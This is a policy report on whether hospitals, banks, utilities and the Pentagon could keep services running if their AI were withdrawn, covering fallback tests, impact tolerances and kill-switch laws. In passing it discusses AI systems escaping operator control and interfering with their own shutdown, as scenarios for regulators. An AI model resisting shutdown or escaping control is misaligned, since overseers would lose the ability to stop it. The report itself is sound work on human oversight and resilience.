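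Michael drew a different lesson from the Pentagon's experience, which was that the department had been wrong to depend on a single model and should have several. Having several protects the department if it has a dispute with one company or if a supplier falls behind its competitors. But it could weaken the department's ability to work without AI, because staff who can always switch to another model have even less reason to practise doing the work by hand.

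A civilian utility would face different problems from the Pentagon's. Most utilities do not have to certify software for secret networks, so they might replace a language model sooner. But few have a budget or a contract large enough to get a new supplier to negotiate within hours. Their AI may also reroute power or run pumps, in which case replacing it means testing how the equipment behaves under the new model. A bad result could affect customers immediately, whereas a poor intelligence summary first reaches an analyst who can question it.

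## Measuring how far a service depends on AI

The Pentagon reported that it had moved 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, but did not explain what it had counted. An operator measuring its dependence on AI also has to decide what to count. The number of systems or users is a poor choice because it does not show what would happen if the AI were withdrawn. Everybody in a bank might use AI to summarise meetings, yet the bank could drop it tomorrow and staff would only have to type the summaries themselves. A fraud-screening model might have only a dozen direct users, but without it the bank might have to hold back thousands of payments.

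### What adoption surveys count

The main source for British finance is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of the 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies that responded used AI. The share was 75 per cent in 2024 and 58 per cent in 2022, but the regulators warn that differences in respondents and scope limit direct comparison. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered 118 firms.

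Only the 105 firms that completed the full survey answered detailed questions about AI agents, and 80 per cent of them had deployed agents, mostly to support people's decisions. Forty-six per cent had agents that act within set rules, 22 per cent had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and 2 per cent, or about two firms, had agents that act with little human involvement. If none of the other 91 firms in the sample had agents, the overall share would be 43 per cent. No more than 9 per cent expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments, so losing agents would probably inconvenience staff before it affected customers.

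How much each system matters to the business is a more useful measure for withdrawal. According to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026), firms rated about 7 per cent of their AI systems as highly material, down from 16 per cent in 2024. The number of such systems still rose, though perhaps partly because the sample was larger. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of all systems but 53 per cent of the highly material ones, so a supplier's system was about 1.8 times as likely to be highly material as one built in-house.

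Firms also know less about the systems they buy. Only 24 per cent reported deep knowledge of these, compared with 77 per cent for their own systems, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A bank can't learn from a contract how many payments it could process without the product. The totals are also skewed, because ten firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported, while almost half the respondents had ten or fewer systems each.

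The most common uses of AI in finance worldwide are internal. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 79 per cent of financial firms were at least piloting AI for process automation and 75 per cent for data visualisation. A firm could probably manage without AI-drawn charts for a month. Its dependence on process automation is harder to judge, because the term could cover anything from filing expenses to checking overnight that a bank's accounts balance.

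US government figures show that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI built into their patient-record systems in 2024, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Use for billing and scheduling grew fastest. The figures count each use equally, although a hospital that lost a billing model would be paid late, while one that lost a model warning of sepsis might miss a patient who was deteriorating.

Pendleton and colleagues contrast banks, where a failed model might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with utilities, where a failed control system might cut off power or water. This understates the risk at banks, some of which would struggle to make payments safely without their fraud models. But the contrast is a reason to ask utilities what each AI system is authorized to do, and what they would fall back on without it, before asking how many systems they have.

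### Five measures that matter for withdrawal

Five quantities say more about whether an operator could remove an AI system:

- the share of the service that the fallback can deliver (q)
- the handover time (h)
- the time that the fallback can keep going (s)
- substitutability, measured here as the time needed to install a lasting replacement (r)
- the number of other operators that rely on the same supplier

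Suppose a service stops as soon as its AI does. If m is the minimum acceptable share of the service and T is the longest tolerable time below it, the operator can manage an emergency withdrawal if:

q ≥ m, h ≤ T and h + s ≥ r

All three conditions have to hold, because even a very fast handover does not make up for a fallback that runs out of staff. An average score for "AI resilience" could therefore be high when a withdrawal would fail. If the service can run for a while on its last forecast or on stored water, the operator has that much longer to complete the handover.

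Operators' weakest point seems to be how long they can sustain a fallback. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an industrial survey by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 15 per cent said they could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. Heads of security were more confident than engineers that plant controls would survive an attack. The survey concerned cyberattacks, which can disable more than the AI, so some plants might last longer if only the AI were withdrawn. The engineers' answers are probably the better guide to working by hand, because engineers would have to do it.

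An operator cannot easily measure how many others share its supplier. In the British survey, the three largest providers accounted for 79 per cent of reported cloud and computing relationships, so the largest must have had at least 26 per cent. These figures cover only computing, and two firms using different clouds might still use the same AI model. A regulator that also collected the names of the models could see overlap that no single firm can.

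Whether an operator can switch its AI off is a separate question from how far its service depends on it. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer, which found most banks unprepared to stop a misbehaving model. A bank could install a kill switch in a week and still have nobody to do the model's work.

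### Impact tolerance in British finance

British financial regulators require firms to decide in advance how much disruption is too much. A firm first identifies its important business services, such as making payments. For each one it sets an impact tolerance, measured as a length of time and by any other useful measure, such as the number of customers affected. Disruption beyond that point could cause intolerable harm to customers or threaten the financial system. The firm then has to map the people, technology and suppliers the service depends on, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios.

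The tolerance applies to the service whether the firm lost its AI through an outage, a court order or its own decision, so it is a good measure for withdrawal. But firms set their own tolerances, and a generous one can make dependence hard to see. A payment service that takes 12 hours to recover without AI would fail with a tolerance of four hours but pass with one of a day.

The scenario matters as much as the tolerance. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 resilience test will include threats from advanced AI. The test covers cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, not the removal of a bank's own AI. A bank that relied on AI to detect and contain attacks might therefore do well in the test but cope badly if that AI were withdrawn.

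### The AI Resilience Framework

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes a way to bring AI into these existing rules. Shelby argues that a service may be unable to continue without an AI system even if that system is accurate, fair and well documented. Different departments often handle the AI's quality and the service's dependence on it, so a model-risk team can approve the AI without anyone adding it to the register of things the service needs.

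The framework therefore starts by mapping every AI component behind each important service, including those inside purchased products. It then sorts each dependency by criticality, which is how badly the service would suffer if the component failed, and by substitutability, which has three classes. A "substitutable" component has an alternative model or provider, a "degradable" one has a reduced or non-AI path that works within the impact tolerance, and an "irreducible" one has no workable fallback. The resulting criticality-substitutability matrix has four tiers.

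| Tier | Criticality | Substitutability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Inform the board, plan an exit and redesign the service so that it has an alternative |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the change |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Limit its use and watch for it spreading into critical services |
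| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

Shelby describes a hypothetical bank that replaces its rules engine, which flags suspicious payments by fixed rules, with a machine-learning model. If the bank scraps the old engine and has no other non-AI method, the model belongs in Tier 1. If it maintains the old rules, the model belongs in Tier 2. A customer-service chatbot also starts in Tier 2, because the bank still has a staffed contact centre, but moves towards Tier 1 if managers cut the centre's staff because the chatbot works well.

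Tier 2 includes both components that have another AI supplier and components that the service can do without. A component with three rival models and no manual method would be in Tier 2, although the service could not continue if the operator had to stop using AI altogether. An operator could separate these cases by classifying each component twice, once for losing the supplier and once for losing AI altogether.

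The framework also covers dependence on each supplier as a whole. One provider might supply a chatbot, office tools and a program that reads new customers' documents. These might not be critical individually, but a firm that lost the provider would lose all of them, and the staff who could cover for one might be unable to cover for all three at once.

### Tolerances for AI that gets worse without stopping

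An impact tolerance that counts only hours of outage can miss a common type of AI failure. In Shelby's example, a lender uses a model to score loan applications, then expands to a new group of customers. The model keeps returning scores on time, but they become less and less accurate. The lender records no breach because the service never goes down.

Shelby's remedy is to set a tolerance for correctness too, with a threshold at which staff treat the model as failed and start the fallback. Staff could check this by giving the model cases whose answers they already know. Suppose it normally gets 95 per cent of them right, staff try 200 new cases a day, and 20 or more errors trigger the fallback. A model still performing at its normal level would make about ten errors a day and reach 20 by chance about once a year. If its accuracy fell to 90 per cent, the test would detect the fall in about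 two days on average.

Taking two days to detect a change may be fine for loans but far too slow for a water treatment plant. Testing more cases each day would detect it sooner, but someone has to prepare the cases, and they have to resemble the conditions in which the model is failing. Shelby also acknowledges that this monitoring is harder when a firm uses a model through an outside service, because the supplier may change the model without telling anyone.

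### Real and fake fallbacks

Shelby's most useful rule is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". A plan for people to take over counts only if those people exist, can still do the work without AI and practise it often enough. If a firm has let its manual process lapse, Shelby would move the component to the irreducible class, even if the register classes it differently. The studies of pilots suggest that even very experienced staff can fail on parts of the job they no longer practise.

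When a service has a real fallback, staff know which readings or events should make them switch the AI off, who on the night shift can order this without calling a manager, and which screens, alarms and documents will still work. They have carried out the change themselves, and somebody senior has watched them keep the service within its limits. A fake fallback is often just one sentence in a risk register, such as "staff will revert to manual operation". To check a fallback, an inspector could ask for three figures: the time staff took to regain stable control, their error rate without the AI, and the share of current staff who have taken part in a drill.

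Executives' confidence is a poor substitute for such figures. KPMG (2026) polled 150 British banking executives and found that 93 per cent believed they could keep their business running through a large AI disruption, but 26 per cent had never run a scenario test for the failure of AI-enabled systems and 47 per cent had run only one. Since 93 and 26 add up to 119, at least 19 per cent must have been confident without having run such a test. KPMG sells advice on these risks, so its findings call for some caution, but the executives had little reason to understate their own testing.

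### Tests, from a meeting room to an unannounced switch-off

Tests become more informative as they become more realistic, and most of them also become more dangerous.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Desk exercise: staff talk through a withdrawal | Missing phone numbers, unclear authority, fallbacks that need each other | False confidence |
| Simulator: staff run a copy of the service without AI | Forgotten skills, slow decisions, misread instruments | False confidence if the copy is out of date |
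| Parallel running: staff do the work unaided while the AI stays in charge | Accuracy and workload on real cases | Tired or distracted staff |
| Planned AI-off shift: staff run the real service without AI | True handover time, hidden links to other tools, share of service kept | Mistakes that reach customers |
| Unannounced AI-off shift | What staff do without preparation or extra people | The same mistakes, possibly during a real fault |

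A desk exercise takes little enough effort to repeat whenever the software changes. But participants guess how long each step would take, and the exercise doesn't test their guesses. An operator who estimates fifteen minutes may never have run the plant without the AI's screen, which a simulator would require them to do.

Parallel running works only if staff can't see the AI's answer before they give their own. It measures their accuracy well but not the consequences of their decisions, because only the AI's instructions reach the equipment. It also needs enough people to do the work twice.

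Among tests that remove the AI from the real service, a planned AI-off shift is the least realistic. The operator can keep the AI running out of sight and let a supervisor restore it if the service nears its limits. To find tools that rely on the AI without anybody knowing, however, the operator has to cut off its output everywhere. A single shift is also too short to show how fast a backlog grows or when staff become exhausted, so at some point the test has to last for days.

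An unannounced test prevents managers from adding staff or choosing a quiet day. Netflix has long used a program that shuts down some of its servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. A mistake can do much more harm in a control room than at a film service, so a utility should run an unannounced test only after several planned shifts have gone well. It should limit the test to one district and have a supervisor who knows about it and can end it.

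The Norwegian colonoscopy trial was in effect a long, planned AI-off test, because doctors kept treating patients after researchers removed the software. It worked as a test because the researchers measured detection both before and after the removal. KPMG's figures imply that up to 74 per cent of the executives had run at least one scenario test, but they do not show whether those tests were meetings or real switch-offs.

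Passing one test without AI is weak evidence that a utility can manage without it. If each test has the same chance f of failing, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f were 53 per cent, a utility would still pass four quarterly tests in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, it would need 59 passes in a row. Utilities will not run 59 full shifts without AI in a year, so they have to learn from details such as which step came closest to failing, and choose harder conditions each time.

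### A water utility that passes two checks and fails the third

As an example with invented figures, suppose a water utility uses AI to run its pumps and treatment works, and has to switch the AI off immediately because an attacker has compromised it. The utility's impact tolerance is four hours below 60 per cent of normal output. Staff need 90 minutes to take over, can then deliver 70 per cent of normal output by hand, and can keep that up for three days. A replacement control system takes three weeks to install.

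| Measure | The utility's figure | What it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover time | 90 minutes | 4 hours or less | Pass |
| Output by hand | 70% | 60% or more | Pass |
| Time the fallback can last | 3 days | 3 weeks, less the handover | Fail |

The utility would look well prepared in a one-shift drill, and its three days would put it ahead of most plants in the survey Zorz describes. But it would have no full fallback for almost 18 days.

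The shortage comes from the rota. Suppose manual operation needs 12 people on duty around the clock, in two 12-hour shifts, so there are 24 individual shifts to fill each day. The utility has 24 trained people, who can each work daily for three days before they need rest. If each then works four shifts a week, they can cover 96 of the 168 shifts needed, or 57 per cent. If output falls in proportion, the utility delivers about 40 per cent of its normal supply, well below its minimum. It would need 42 trained people to keep up the full manual service, 18 more than it has.

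Cutting the handover from 90 minutes to 30 would not help. The utility could train the 18 extra people, or keep a conventional controller installed and tested so that the replacement takes less than three days. If other utilities have lost the same AI, the wait for a replacement could be longer than three weeks. For example, if ten utilities need new systems and the installer can work on only two at a time, the last two will wait 15 weeks.

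The two passes are less secure than they look. In a hot week, when demand is 30 per cent above normal, output at 70 per cent of normal meets only 54 per cent of demand. The four hours start when the supply falls below the minimum, which may be well before anybody decides to withdraw the AI. If the AI has been running the pumps badly without setting off an alarm, staff have two and a half hours to notice and still leave time for a 90-minute handover.

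In a planned withdrawal of a sound AI system, staff would have to work by hand only during the changeover, and three days would probably be plenty.

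## What laws and official plans require

The water utility in that example needed 18 more trained people, and hardly any law would require it to train them. Laws on AI mostly require that somebody can stop a system, but very few require that the service can continue afterwards. The closest ones are for banks, not for power or water companies.

### How often people stop a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, to study how stopping works in practice. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read the reports on 1,400 incidents and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped it, and what could have stopped it. Where they disagreed, Perez applied rules fixed in advance, and personally decided the cases that involved physical harm or AI agents. Excluding the 187 incidents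 in which AI was only incidental left 1,213.

In 972 of those, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the AI. In the other 241, companies withdrew 76 systems themselves, governments and regulators ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system, what most people mean by a kill switch, stopped only 32.

Perez judged that a stop was possible but missing in 632 of the 972 incidents. In 506 of those, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. For infrastructure, the technology is probably missing more often than the authority. The technology was missing in 51 of the 64 cases with physical harm and in 30 of the 35 with autonomous agents. A system that reroutes power by itself is more like these cases than the deepfakes and biased risk scores that make up much of the database. The evidence on machinery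 is thin, though, because 18 of the 51 physical-harm cases involved chatbots.

The 80 per cent figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that people fail to stop, because stops that prevent harm are seldom reported. Perez also counted only stops that interrupted the harm. When a security robot ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the incident counts as having no stop.

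The coding is also less certain than it looks. The two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the AI, but two coders who each answered "nothing" at random four times in five would agree at least 64 per cent of the time. The models agreed in only 60 per cent of incidents on what could have stopped it. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed and corrected five.

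The study's main limitation for understanding withdrawal is that it covers what stopped the AI but not how well the service ran without it. A hospital that switched off a faulty model and then cancelled a week of operations would count the same as one that carried on.

### Laws that require a stop

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements on stopping AI systems in seven: the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian act on labelling AI content. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide a way to stop a system while it is running. None of the forty sets out the order of steps for shutting a system down or when it may start again.

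Under the older Korean law, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. A hospital that cannot treat patients without its AI might have good cause. If so, the services that depend most on AI would have the strongest legal grounds for leaving it on.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure. The system must "come to a halt in a safe state", which the Act does not define. A water pump that stops without bursting a pipe is arguably in a safe state, even if the town it supplies loses its water.

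Article 15 allows suppliers to achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither redundancy nor such plans are mandatory, and a second copy of the same AI could count as redundancy. The Act therefore requires a stop button but not a fallback for the service.

It may not even cover the systems that matter most for withdrawal. The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A recital in the Act as adopted in 2024 describes these components as protecting the infrastructure or people without being necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI that monitors for dangerous water pressure fits that description, but one that schedules the pumps might not, even though the utility would find it harder to operate without the scheduling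 system.

These duties have also been delayed, according to Shelby, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reports that the amendment that delayed them, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. Most systems already on the market when the duties start will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, so a utility could run an AI system bought in 2026 for years without the stop button the Act would otherwise require.

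The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would give the government the power to stop a running AI system. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on 23 July with one co-sponsor. In October, Perez listed it as referred to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

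The bill applies to companies that offer AI to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, if the AI took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident, such as the AI interfering with its own shutdown, or unintended conduct by the AI causing ten deaths or $100 million of damage. A company that disobeyed an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

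One clause does concern the services that rely on the AI. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to move dependent operations "to a backup system or an earlier version", and also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The Secretary could still leave that requirement out of the rules. An earlier version of the same model could also have the same fault. And the duty would fall on the AI company, which can offer a utility an older model but cannot provide the staff to run the utility's control room.

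A utility would have little influence once an order was issued. The AI company would have to notify users as soon as practicable, which could be after the shutdown. Only the company could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during this time. A first decision could therefore take up to seven days, while the water utility in the earlier example could run fully by hand for three days.

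### Laws and guidance on carrying on without AI

Montana came close to requiring a real fallback for critical infrastructure controlled by AI. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers, but the bill as introduced would also have required whoever deployed the AI to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. They would have had to test a plan for keeping the facility running without the AI and review it every year.

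Montana legislators removed both duties before passing the act. The enacted version requires a risk management policy, which the deployer may write after the AI is running. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. That framework calls for ways to disengage or deactivate an AI system, but it is voluntary, and the act only requires a deployer to consider it. A deployer can also comply by having a plan prepared under federal requirements.

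In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partners ask operators to build in failsafe mechanisms, add AI failures to their incident response plans, and keep the manual skills they would need without AI. Together with the advice to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, these measures cover much of what a withdrawal plan needs. But the guidance is not binding, and it sets no minimum level of service, handover time or frequency of drills that an inspector could check.

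The closest thing to a law on withdrawing AI is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires these firms to have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the contract without disrupting its business or harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the work to another supplier or back in-house, and test and review the plan. Its contract must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running.

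This article of DORA doesn't mention AI, but Shelby explains that an AI system supporting a financial service counts as information and communication technology, so the full set of rules applies to it. Shelby distinguishes rules like the AI Act, which address whether a system is fit to rely on, from DORA and the British resilience rules, which address whether the service can continue when the system isn't.

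Even so, a bank can meet DORA's exit-plan requirement by arranging to switch to another AI supplier, without planning how to work without AI. The transition period depends on the supplier being willing and legally able to continue, which Anthropic was not in the June 2026 suspension. The exit duty covers only outside suppliers, so a bank that builds its own model falls under DORA's general rules on business continuity instead.

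| Text | Must somebody be able to stop the AI? | Must the service be able to go on without it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems | No; backup plans are optional | Infrastructure duties start in December 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, for the largest AI companies | No; the Secretary must only consider it | Bill, in subcommittee as of October 2026 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | No explicit duty | No; legislators removed the clause | Enacted in 2025 |
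| CISA's guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |
| DORA | The firm must be able to leave the supplier | Yes, but another AI supplier is enough | In force, for finance only |

### Who may order a stop, and who could carry it out

Lawmakers have not settled who should be able to stop a powerful AI system. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) writes that it is "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

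Perez finds that in the EU, the power to stop an AI system is divided among the person overseeing it, the organisation using it, its supplier and a public authority. The AI Act sets the order in which they must inform each other but not the order in which they must act, and it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. No public authority can order the use of the stop button. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 gives AI security tasks to five senior officials without naming a lead. The Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension that same month, is not among them.

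An organisation that uses a high-risk AI system in the EU must suspend its use if the organisation has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. But the supplier writes the instructions, and the organisation usually can't inspect the model. A utility with no fallback also has a strong motive to wait for better evidence before suspending a system.

Even an agreed decision could be slow to carry out. In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US authorities could cut the electricity to a data centre to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. They concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both quickly and lawfully. Their analysis concerns a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. They accept that people might quickly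 disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe.

Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, after attempts by the developer, the cloud provider and the data centre's operator have failed. Several obstacles are institutional. A developer may refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, and officials may not agree soon enough that the system is out of control. If the data centre's operator is unwilling, a court can compel it. Colgan and colleagues consider this the realistic route, but it takes time. Disconnecting the site from the internet means reaching many private companies, under laws that are untested or poorly suited to the purpose.

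They also find that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Perez's survey supports this, since none of the forty texts in force covers an AI system's servers, processors or power supply.

A utility would be better off with an order that was addressed to it directly, named the AI system and gave it as many hours to hand over as the danger allowed. A faster legal power to cut a data centre's electricity would leave no time for a handover, and everyone else who used the data centre could lose their service too.

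### The case against stop powers

Opponents fear that a power to stop AI would do more harm than the AI. A commentator quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* warns that people can abuse the authority for political, commercial or institutional ends if it is too concentrated, but that spreading it too widely makes it useless when it matters. In 2026 the Washington Examiner ran an opinion piece against the House bill under the headline *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*.

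Attackers could also misuse the power to order a stop. Each additional person who holds it is someone else an attacker can impersonate, and a false order to a supplier could remove the same AI from many control rooms at once. Perez proposes authenticating every command and verifying that its sender has authority over that particular system. These checks take time, so a regulator would have to practise them too.

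In *AI models are escaping their cages*, Lieu's office replies to critics that federal action would hold AI companies accountable without preventing them from innovating. The reply does not address the worry that a minister could switch off a rival's supplier.

A better reply is that governments can already stop AI and do so without clear rules. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument, made about the June suspension, that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national security matter but no coherent law on when or by what standard to use it. Rejecting a stop law would leave that power in place, with fewer limits on it.

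Perez proposes limits that would answer much of the objection. Each emergency order would identify the activity to stop, give reasons, spare other users as far as possible, and expire after a short period unless the government showed again that the order was necessary. It would also state the conditions for restarting the AI, and those affected could get a prompt review. The House bill provides for review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting. A utility needs to know both to plan shifts, because staff who can cover three days of manual work may not be able to cover three months.

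These limits reduce needless stops, but officials will still sometimes act on evidence that turns out to be wrong. A working fallback makes such mistakes less harmful, and it helps wherever the AI comes from. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). The headline quotes the argument that Britain would remain exposed to systems built in America. Britain can require its own water companies to be able to operate without AI, even if it can't switch off a model in an American data centre.

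### Proposals for a duty to keep the service going

Perez would give hospitals, banks and utilities a legal duty to sustain essential services while their AI is interrupted. They would have to provide only a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Each sector would have its own rules, because an interruption does more harm in some sectors than in others. The authority that orders AI shutdowns would need a similar plan for itself, so that it never depended on a system it might have to shut down.

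Where an AI agent controls physical equipment, Perez would also require a clearly marked manual control that anyone present could use to start a safe stop, without a password or technical knowledge. This suits a robot or a kitchen appliance. In a treatment works or a grid control room, an abrupt stop can be dangerous, so the control would have to start an orderly handover to conventional controls. Institutions would also keep offline copies of essential records where the AI could not alter them, and test restoring those copies.

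According to Perez, no existing law on continuity imposes such a duty. Perez's examples are American: a health data rule, two grid cybersecurity standards and a handbook for bank examiners. The claim is weaker for European finance, where DORA and the British impact tolerances already require much of what the duty would. Legislators could extend those rules to power and water, and add that the fallback for the minimum service must not use AI. The proposal does not specify how fast the handover must be, how long the fallback must last or how often staff must practise, so sector rules would have to set those figures.

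Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies apply established practices for reducing the risks of new technology to AI in infrastructure. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that those utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They want the remedies in place now, before AI becomes so embedded that fixing problems or reversing course is prohibitively expensive. They also consider this a good time because heavy investment in AI has given the build-out enough momentum to absorb the cost of resilience.

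The argument about timing is persuasive. Suppose legislators pass a law in year 3 that requires fallback capacity and gives utilities two years to comply. If the utility with 100 operators from the earlier illustration waits until the deadline to comply, it will still have enough operators to pass an inspection, but its last instructor in manual operation will have retired.
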